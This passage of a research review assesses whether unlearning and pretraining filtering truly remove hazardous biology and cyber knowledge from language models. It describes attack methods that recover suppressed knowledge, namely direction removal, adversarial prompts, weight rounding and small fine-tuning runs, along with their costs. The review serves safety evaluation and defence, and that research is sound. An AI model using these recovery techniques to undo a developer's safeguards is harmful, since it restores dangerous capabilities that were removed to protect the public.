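Here *M*(*t*) is the activation that the model being trained computes for token *t* at one chosen layer, and *M*₀(*t*) is the original model's activation for the same token and layer. *u* is a random direction, and *c* sets how far to push the activation along it. The squared double bars mean squared distance.

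The first term is small when all hazardous text produces nearly the same meaningless activation. The second is small when the activations for harmless text stay close to their original values, and α sets the weight of this term. In a made-up two-dimensional example, let *c* · *u* be (0, 5). A hazardous token with activation (3, 1) contributes 9 + 16 = 25 to the first term, and moving its activation to (0.5, 4.5) reduces that to 0.5.

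Neither term refers to the weights that store a fact. A network can satisfy both by recognising hazardous text and adding noise to the activations, while still storing every fact. RMU also adjusts the weights in only three neighbouring layers and leaves the rest unchanged.

The first scores were nevertheless impressive for their time. An early version of the method, called CUT, used a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge in place of a random one. It produced these results:

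| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before and after | 65.5%, 29.3% | 42.9%, 24.9% | 58.5%, 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, before and after | 76.3%, 30.9% | 45.8%, 29.2% | 72.9%, 69.0% |

The small loss on MMLU hid a larger one in neighbouring subjects, as scores on its virology and computer security questions fell sharply.

Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge in the unlearned model. Probes trained on half of the questions did only slightly better than chance on the other half, at every layer. An automated search for adversarial text got the original Yi-34B to answer two sample questions in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They concluded that the method did more than mask the information. Fine-tuning was outside their threat model, because a company that keeps its weights private can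 always unlearn just before it releases the model to users.

### Recovery without new information

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B with stronger tools. For comparison, they trained two more copies, one with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes hazardous answers less likely, and one with DPO to refuse questions on the WMDP topics. They counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a refusal could not hide knowledge. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions.

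| WMDP biology accuracy | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt at recovery | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers off intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Adversarial text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pruning selected neurons | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on five hazardous examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

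The best result against RMU, 64.7%, involved no training. It was 0.3 points above the original model's score, a difference of about four questions, which is well within chance. The researchers compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, found one direction per layer that separated them, and removed it while the model ran, much as Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction. One direction per layer cannot carry the answers to 1,273 questions, so the answers must still have been in the unlearned model's weights, where RMU had suppressed them.

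An undated LessWrong post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, reports that removing directions that separated forgotten from retained material restored accuracy for some unlearning methods, while removing random or matched control directions did not. Two methods showed no confirmed recovery, but this is weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

Results from fine-tuning on harmless material support the same conclusion. Ten examples from the retain set, which does not overlap with the hazardous material, raised the RMU model's score to 61.6%, and a thousand fully restored all three models.

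The second row of the table shows why the original probes were misleading. RMU fills the activations with noise from an early layer onwards, so a probe can't read the facts even though the weights still hold them. The probes make the refusal-trained model look far worse than the RMU model (48.2% against 31.8%), but fine-tuning on five examples reverses the order.

Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning in its current form is not fundamentally different from ordinary safety training. NPO was harder to undo, which they read as a sign of deeper unlearning, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by six points. They also note that the adversarial text could make the RMU model discuss hazardous topics fluently again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident, so a good multiple-choice score doesn't show that a model can give usable help.

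### Testing facts that the retraining left out

When researchers fine-tune an unlearned model on hazardous text and its score rises, the model may have recalled answers it still held or learned them again from the text. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to distinguish the two in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made a model unlearn all of them. Then they retrained the model on some of the facts (T) and measured its accuracy on the rest (V).

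Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer uses unlearning to remove 1,000 such facts from a model. A tester retrains the model on 800 of them and asks four-option questions about the other 200. If those 200 facts are gone from the weights, the model can only guess, and it will get about 50 right, give or take 6. Suppose it gets 130. Guessing would almost never produce that score, and the retraining didn't include these facts, so they must have stayed in the weights. The unlearning had suppressed the facts in a general way, and retraining on the 800 undid that suppression for the other 200 too.

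The standard behind the test is strict. If *Y* is the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and *U* the unlearning procedure, the information is gone only if

I(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, and had the model learned that date instead, the weights after unlearning should look no different.

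The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. WMDP needed heavy editing first, because many of its questions duplicate each other or call on the same skill. Only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions survived. Deeb and Roger report

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

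For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU, when the loss of other knowledge was 5% or less. Because correct guesses count towards the score, a rate of 88% does not quite mean that 88% of the knowledge survived. If the original model scored 70%, a rate of 88% would be an accuracy of 61.6%. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from both accuracies leaves 36.6 out of 45, or 81%. A model that had lost all of the knowledge would still have a rate of 36% from guessing.

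Two controls make the result convincing. In the first, the researchers retrained a model that had never seen any of the invented birthdays. Its best accuracy on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, so retraining does little for a model that has nothing to recover. In the second, they deliberately hid knowledge in a model. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

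However, when the researchers taught a model the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, near what guessing would give. An earlier version of the paper had reported recovery here, but some names in that dataset appeared twice with different birthdays. A reviewer's question led to the discovery of the mistake, and correcting it changed the result. Facts taught by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, and an evaluation that first teaches a model the facts it will unlearn may overstate how well the method works.

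A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering the facts in T would not uncover those in V. The test also does not work for skills such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent pieces.

### How far a failed attack can be trusted

Unlearned models may withstand many attacks and still fail against one that nobody tried. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that testing with prompts alone gives a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, because a more effective prompt may exist. They propose also changing the model's weights or activations, which makes the test harsher than the conditions the model is expected to face.

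They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting models in eleven ways, five through prompts and six through tampering. The fluency column gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

| WMDP biology accuracy | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
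| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tampering attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting would have looked almost perfect if tested only with prompts, since the best prompt gained just two points, but tampering gained forty. TAR, a safeguard trained to resist fine-tuning, held up well, but the model could barely hold a conversation.

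Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. Some of the text came from the forget set, so part of the recovery could be new learning, a possibility that Deeb and Roger's design rules out. New learning is unlikely to explain much of the recovery, because a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

Tampering also gave a conservative estimate of what prompt attacks could do. In 64 of 65 models taken from different stages of unlearning, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks. In 60 of the 65, it matched or beat a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. But tampering also gives only a lower bound, because a more skilled tamperer might recover more.

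### Faults in multiple-choice scores

Most of these results are based on multiple-choice accuracy. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027; first posted October 2025) compares twelve unlearning methods and also tests the models on answers written in their own words. A second model judged whether each written answer implied the correct one. The entailment score is the share of answers that did, and it was 0.70 for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

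| | Multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP | Entailment score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 28% | 0.02 | 46% |
| RMU | 27% | 0.16 | 60% |

RMU and NPO look equally good on multiple-choice questions. In free answers, the RMU model still revealed some of the material, while the NPO model revealed almost none. But NPO's low score is poor evidence that the knowledge was removed. On a sample question, the NPO model answered by repeating a meaningless string, and it had made all four answer letters unlikely, whereas RMU had mainly changed which were more likely. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a wrong choice comes from lost knowledge, a changed ranking of the options, or a model that can no longer write.

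ELM's results show how much the test format matters. It had the lowest multiple-choice score of the eight methods that Che and colleagues compared, but the highest entailment score of the twelve methods here, at 0.38.

The ranking of unlearning methods also depends on the kind of further training. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model either on the forget set or on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. Training on the forget set did more damage overall. Methods like NPO, which push the model's outputs away from the original's, generally withstood that training better than RMU did, but the order could reverse when the training used unrelated tasks.

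In one test, researchers used no training data and only rounded a model's weights to 4 bits, which saves memory and adds no information. On a separate benchmark, in which a model learns the contents of some books and then unlearns them, this rounding raised the NPO model's score on the forgotten books from 2.1 to 30.3. The knowledge had evidently survived in the weights, hidden by changes so small that rounding erased them. On WMDP, the same rounding left NPO's score at 28%, so rounding does not always restore unlearned knowledge.

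### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

If the old weights still contain the knowledge, a developer can train a new network instead of reusing them. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network.

In the first experiment, researchers trained a network of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a reference model of the same design on English alone. Then they trained two students to imitate the reference model until both matched it almost perfectly. One student started from the bilingual network's weights and the other from random weights. When they then trained both students on Korean, the first learned it quickly, while the second learned at about the speed of the reference model. The first student still had Korean in its weights, even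 though it had behaved like the second. A second experiment, which removed multiplication and division from a network that could also add and subtract, gave the same result.

A developer rarely has such a reference model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning methods to the original network and distilled the result into a randomly initialized one. The student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, so it can't learn what never appears in them. The students relearned the removed material much more slowly than the unlearned teachers did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen it. The benefit is smaller when the teacher suppresses the material only weakly. In arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU still answered 6.8% of the forbidden problems correctly, compared with 1.3% for the best method, and its student was less robust.

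Training a new network costs a great deal, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. Each weight becomes

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number,

where α sets the amount of damage and β the amount of noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 and gains a little noise. At α = 1 and β = 1, nothing of the old network is left. More damage bought more robustness and needed more repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as retraining on filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing cost.

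This is the best evidence that a developer can nearly remove a capability instead of only suppressing it, but it comes from small networks with skills as separable as two languages. The test on hazardous knowledge used Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and β = 0, so every weight shrank by a quarter and the old network largely remained. The model resisted seven fine-tuning attacks better than after unlearning alone. It also lost nearly five points on MMLU, and some rival methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining had used. That explanation is plausible, but it needs to be tested in a larger experiment. All the attacks used fine-tuning, so the results do not cover adversarial prompts or the removal of directions.

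### Methods from 2026

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, divides the possible outcomes of unlearning into behavioural suppression, weakening of the internal representations, and true forgetting, where the model is equivalent to one retrained without the data. It finds that none of the families of methods it reviews achieves true forgetting.

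Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for the failures and a remedy. They sorted the directions in a model's activations by how much the activations vary along them across the forget set. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along those, and retraining mainly changed them back. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive that the share of the change along direction *k* that an attacker reverses in *T* steps is about

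1 − exp(−*c* × σ_*k*² × *T*),

where σ_*k*² is the variance along that direction and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* × σ_*k*² is 0.1 for a dominant direction and 0.001 for a minor one. After 30 steps the attacker has reversed 95% of the first change and 3% of the second.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which steers the changes into the minor directions. They combined it with two base methods, RMU and MLP Breaking, and with CIR, a 2025 technique by Sondej and Yang that filters the dominant directions out of the weight updates. They evaluated the results with Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 65.1% on MMLU.

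| WMDP cybersecurity, held-out facts | After unlearning | After retraining on the other facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The last row improves greatly on the 2024 methods. Retraining brings the model only a few points above guessing, and the model keeps nearly all of its general knowledge. CIR contributes more of the gain than MCU, which does little when added to RMU alone. The biology results for RMU are also weaker. Retraining still restores accuracy to 47.6% with CIR and 48.7% with MCU, compared with 64.0% originally.

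The formula suggests that the knowledge may be obstructed rather than absent. The minor direction in the example would reach 95% after 3,000 steps. That is a hundred times as many as the dominant direction needs, but a patient attacker could run them. Xiao and colleagues reply that the corrections an attacker needs along minor directions differ between examples and cancel out in training, so even unlimited steps would not reliably restore those directions.

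If so, their method may be close to the case that Deeb and Roger warned about. Retraining on some facts uncovers others because many facts share the dominant directions. Changes along minor directions may hide each fact more or less separately, in which case we would expect a low score on V even if the facts were still in the weights. Retraining on V itself, and comparing the relearning curve with that of a model that never saw the material, would help to tell whether the facts are gone.

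## Dangerous knowledge left out of pretraining

Comparing an unlearned model with one that never saw the hazardous material requires pretraining the second model, which is expensive. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this under a computing contract worth $476,000. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, and for some of them removed text about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. The models have the same architecture and saw the same amount of text, so differences in what they know should come from the filtering.

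The developer chose the data with safety in mind, so this kind of safety is not intrinsic in origin. But if the filter works, the safety doesn't depend on a trained behaviour that fine-tuning could remove, because the model has no dangerous knowledge to uncover.

### The filter and the test

The filter has two stages. In the first, a program checks each document against a list of 6,178 biological terms that a language model extracted from papers on hazardous topics. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the remaining documents and removes those it scores as hazardous. Even when O'Brien and colleagues used both stages throughout, the filtering added less than 1% to the computation for training.

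They compared two strengths of filter. The strong filter removes every document the list flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a final phase of 50 billion higher-quality tokens. The weak filter is the same in the main phase but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

On labelled documents, the list caught about 98% of the hazardous ones. That figure is less reassuring for ordinary web text, because the test's web documents came from those the list had already flagged, which excluded any hazardous pages it had missed. The filtered models may therefore have seen some of the material.

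The researchers also found serious faults in their measure, the biology questions of the WMDP test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. Three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues reported the other 868 separately. They also made a 1,076-question version in which the options never appear together. The model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length.

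| Accuracy | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 questions answerable from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

On the full test, both filtered models score below the rule of always picking the longest answer, so a score of 40% is little evidence that they know the biology. When the options are scored separately, the models do about as well as guessing. They still score roughly nine points above chance on the 868 questions, which could reflect subtler shortcuts, knowledge of ordinary biology, or hazardous documents that the filter missed.

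The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained the weakly filtered and unfiltered models on about 99,000 more documents of such questions. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

The larger weakness is that the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with. It scores 36.3% when the options are scored separately, compared with 46.3% for the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Filtering could therefore lower the score by only about 11 points before it reached the level of random guessing.

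### Retraining the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues had tested under the name representation rerouting. Circuit breaking trains a finished model further, pushing its activations for hazardous text to right angles with those the same text used to produce, and keeping its activations for harmless text near their old values. This is meant to scramble the model's processing of hazardous text. In tests without tampering, circuit breaking suppressed biology scores about as well as filtering did.

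Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly restored the biology score of the model with circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. The articles were unrelated to the removed biology, so the circuit-broken model must have kept the knowledge in its weights. The filtered models' unchanged scores are good evidence that they lack the knowledge, because trained behaviour that only hid it would probably have weakened under the same fine-tuning.

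Adversarial fine-tuning is the best-known result in *Deep Ignorance*, but it gives weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent. *Deep Ignorance* trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from papers on hazardous topics, compared with at most 1,570 steps in Deeb and Roger. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the post-training safeguards did. But the training data includes papers that experts used to write the test questions, so training on it teaches the answers. The experiment therefore measures how long a model takes to learn the material, whether or not it knew any of it before.

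Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the training needed to undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing, provided the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not very many but argue that the text would be harder to obtain than the computing. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly hazardous material could be harder to assemble.

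Maiwald and colleagues measured directly how hard it is to recover filtered knowledge in protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. As the unfiltered models grew, they got better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The filtered models improved only 36% as much, so filtering hurt the larger models more. On other proteins, the two groups improved equally.

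Fine-tuning on the removed protein families still restored the lost performance at every model size. The cost rose with size but stayed trivial for anyone who had the data. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences cost between $47 and $79.

These models were retrained on the material the filter had removed, and a model can learn something new quickly from good examples. Relearning the knowledge with little training therefore does not show that the models had it before. Filtering can keep knowledge out of a model without making it very resistant to tampering.

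### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact may still be able to use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models performed well. Models with circuit breaking often failed even though the abstract contained the answer.

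The two safeguards therefore cover different weaknesses, and combining them protected better against several attacks than either did alone. None of the models, including those with both safeguards, resisted fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

A filtered model lacks the removed facts but can still read a technical passage and draw conclusions from it. A claim that the model is intrinsically safe therefore covers what its weights contain, but little of what it can do with a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine to find the passage without the model, which limits how much the model adds. They also expect filtering to work for precise knowledge but not for propensities such as producing toxic text.

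### Confining knowledge to weights that developers can delete

Any filter misses some documents, and those train the whole network. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the damage with selective gradient masking. Before training starts, the developer reserves a small set of weights for the unwanted subject. Documents labelled as being about that subject update only the reserved weights. For documents confidently labelled as something else, the network runs with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learns to do without them. All other documents train the network normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

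The method can also handle unlabelled documents. Once the reserved weights specialise in the subject, unlabelled text about it mostly changes those weights too. To measure how much still leaked into the rest of the network, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary networks on English stories plus known amounts of Spanish, and recorded how well each predicted Spanish. A masked network trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary network trained on 965,000. The leak was therefore 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000, or about 0.7%.

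For a more realistic test, they trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep biology out. Then they fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model did. The model treated with RMU, which scrambles activations after pretraining, needed 13 million biology tokens. A model with only biology filtered out of its training data needed 85 million. Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well raised this to 92 million, the same number as for selective gradient masking.

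The masked model did train on biology, but after the deletion it relearned the subject about as slowly as models that had seen little of it, as we would expect if the deletion removed nearly all the knowledge. Part of the slowness may be because masking also left the model slightly worse at general text. To allow for this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models stopped early, at the same level of general performance. Late in retraining, the masked model's curve converged with that of the model filtered for biology alone.

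### Removing single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made the filter finer instead. Their classifier marks individual tokens, so the filter can target one medical sentence in a history article and leave the rest alone. In one version, the model still reads the marked tokens but does not learn to predict them. The other version replaces them with a blank marker. The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

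At the largest size, the model trained with blanked tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For the model trained with whole documents removed, the figure was about 1/30. The two models differed much less in how much retraining they needed to relearn the material. Blanking took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to undo as RMU, and document filtering took 1.5 times as many as RMU, so blanking took roughly nine times as many as document filtering. How badly a model performs before retraining is therefore a poor guide to how long retraining will take.

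RMU shows the same thing more clearly. The RMU model started out far worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but its error fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while theirs fell gradually. The early drop suggests that fine-tuning removed an obstacle to using knowledge the model already had.

A linear probe separated medical text from other text almost as accurately using the filtered models' activations as using the unfiltered model's. The probe did worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, and Rathi and Radford suspect that the filtered models had mainly learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A probe will therefore probably find signs of a removed subject even if the model has learned almost nothing about it.

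### Slower than a model that never learned

If a safeguard can at best make knowledge absent, no model should relearn a subject more slowly than one that never saw it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a model that does. They also used medicine as a stand-in, and began by removing the most medical fifth of the training text. They then used the most medical part of what they had removed as negative examples. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, the model took one step of gradient ascent on this text:

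new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the error on medical text.

Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to make the text easier to predict, so adding it has the opposite effect. Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned the models on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, and counted how many tokens each needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting held-out PubMed text.

| Millions of PubMed tokens needed | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1.03B |
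|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering with DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At about a billion parameters, DETER's model needed 20 times as many tokens to learn medicine as the model for which Glarou and Jaggi only filtered the data. Both models were trained on the same filtered text and were almost equally good at general text. If the filtered model learned medicine as fast as a model starting from scratch would, then knowing even less cannot explain why DETER's model was slower, and something must be obstructing its learning.

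One possible explanation is that DETER's model started fine-tuning with a much higher error. Its error on PubMed was then 8.04 above the unfiltered model's, while the filtered model's was 0.21 above. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability given to the correct next token was, on a geometric average, about 3,100 times lower for DETER's model than for the unfiltered model, and 1.2 times lower for the filtered model.

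However, distance alone cannot explain the result. The RMU model started 4.05 above the unfiltered model and caught up after 0.15 million tokens. A comparison of two 113-million-parameter models is even clearer. They differed only in whether ordinary training and suppression shared the running averages that guide weight updates. One started 10.99 above the unfiltered model and the other 0.47 above, yet they needed similar numbers of tokens, 1.62 and 1.66 times as many as filtering.

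The factor of 20 needs some care because the filtered model's count is so small. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the filtered model caught up after two or three steps and DETER's model after about 51. A hundred thousand tokens is too little text to learn medicine from, and the filtered models did not learn it. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's error on medical questions was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 above it when their PubMed scores matched. The filtered model had probably adapted to PubMed's style and vocabulary without learning much medicine.

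DETER's advantage over document filtering also appears on the medical questions. At the two largest sizes, Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning well past the point where the PubMed scores matched. At the end, DETER's model still did worse on the questions than the document-filtered model, but was level with the token-filtered model. The obstruction therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain for medical knowledge.

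Glarou and Jaggi also do not know whether DETER's model differs from the filtered one in the medical knowledge it retains or in how it organises that knowledge alongside other subjects. Gradient ascent uses the medical documents to determine which weights to change, so the final weights depend on what those documents contained. Deeb and Roger's strict standard requires that the weights reveal nothing about the removed facts. By that standard, DETER's model could contain more medical information than the filtered model, even though it relearns more slowly.

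### How to read a relearning curve

Slow relearning therefore does not show that a model lacks the knowledge. Even a relearning curve that matches the reference model's is inconclusive if a developer has suppressed the material. In an invented example, a model with no knowledge of a subject learns it in 100 steps, one for each percent. A second model still has 60% of the knowledge in hidden form, but an obstruction makes learning take 2.5 times as long. It needs 40 × 2.5 = 100 steps to learn the rest, the same number as the model that started with none.

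Deeb and Roger's test could distinguish these two models, because only the second might recover facts that the retraining left out. Teaching both models an unrelated new subject would also help. If the second is slow to learn that too, its training has damaged its general ability to learn, and its slowness on the removed subject is weak evidence about that subject in particular.

The shape of the curve carries information that its end points do not. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to use it by measuring how much a model absorbs over the whole of training:

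excess description length = Σ (error on each example before training on it) − *n* × (final error on new examples),

where *n* is the number of examples and the errors are in bits. Suppose two models each train on five examples, and both end with an error of 1 bit on new ones. The first model's errors along the way are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 8, so it absorbed 8 − 5 = 3 bits. The second model's errors are 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 13, so it absorbed 8 bits. Both started at 4 and finished at 1, but the first needed far less information to get there, as we would expect if it already had the capability.

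Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and toy examples. They also show that learning the answer format can cause rapid early improvement unrelated to the capability, which may be what happened in the filtered model's first steps on PubMed. However, the measure would not distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. A model like DETER's would absorb many bits because training has to undo the suppression, so a tester would still need a reference model to know how many bits it takes to learn the subject itself.

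To show convincingly that a model lacks the dangerous knowledge, researchers thus need two reference models of the same design, an unfiltered one to show what full recovery looks like and one that never saw the material to show how fast a model learns it from scratch. All three models should start with similar general ability and retrain on the same text. Training settings should be tuned separately for each, since a badly tuned attack can make any safeguard look durable. If the knowledge is absent, the tested model should follow the untaught model's learning curve from the first steps onwards, on more than one measure of the subject. It should also do no better than the untaught model on facts that the retraining left out.

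Lee and colleagues came close to this with their network that relearned Korean about as fast as one trained only on English learned it. The filtered models in the larger studies are less perfect references. In a test, Glarou and Jaggi's document filter removed 99% of the medical documents, but it missed the rest, along with medical sentences in documents about other things.

### Why token counts from different studies do not compare

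The number of tokens needed for recovery depends on the whole experiment as well as on the safeguard:

| | Shilov and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 254 million | 1.03 billion |
| Subject removed | Biology | Medicine |
| Retraining text | Half biology, half other articles | Medical papers only |
| Tokens on the subject per step | 260,000 | 40,960 |
| Recovery after document filtering | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
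| Recovery after RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million |
| Recovery with the new method | 92 million | 2.09 million |

The counts for filtering in the two columns differ by a factor of about 900. A single retraining step in Shilov and colleagues' experiment used more text on the removed subject than Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed in total. The target also differs, because the models in each study have to match that study's own unfiltered model on its own test text. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are a third kind of quantity, the size of the largest attack, and O'Brien and colleagues judged that attack's success by answers to questions.

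Ratios within a study are safer, but they don't generalize well to other studies either. RMU needed about a seventh as many tokens as filtering in Shilov and colleagues' experiment and two-thirds as many in Rathi and Radford's. In Glarou and Jaggi's, it needed one and a half times as many, partly because they applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, so its effect could add to that of filtering.

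Studies disagree about how model size affects recovery of the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining budget to recover it, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share. Raw counts would make selective gradient masking look 44 times as durable as DETER, but Glarou and Jaggi leave a direct comparison of the two methods to future work.

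## Models trained for safety from the start

The most explicit claims of built-in safety come from researchers who use pretraining to control how a model behaves as well as what it knows. Aydin and colleagues want developers to commit to values "from training token 1 onward", so that values become hard to separate from knowledge and skills. They would have an existing chat model rewrite the training text as the experience of a single "I". *Moby Dick*, for example, would open with a remark that "I" am reading it today. The chat model would pass on values it had acquired in post-training. They offer no experiments to support the proposal, so the evidence must come from less radical projects.

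### SafeLM

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) introduced SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model described there as "natively safe". Classifiers scored web documents for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3 to keep the facts but explain the risks, which produced about 100 billion tokens of new text. Documents that scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which someone politely declines a harmful request, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct turned those conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

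The researchers also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages, at 5% of positions, so that the model would learn to predict the tag when a text turns harmful. Their decoding method, SafeBeam, keeps several candidate continuations as the model writes and uses those predictions to drop, at each step, the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

Before any post-training, SafeLM completed 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for a standard base model. After the same instruction and safety training, both had attack success rates near zero. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, then nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate, while SafeLM's rose only slightly. The researchers repeated this test as they added each kind of data:

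| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | 8.4% |

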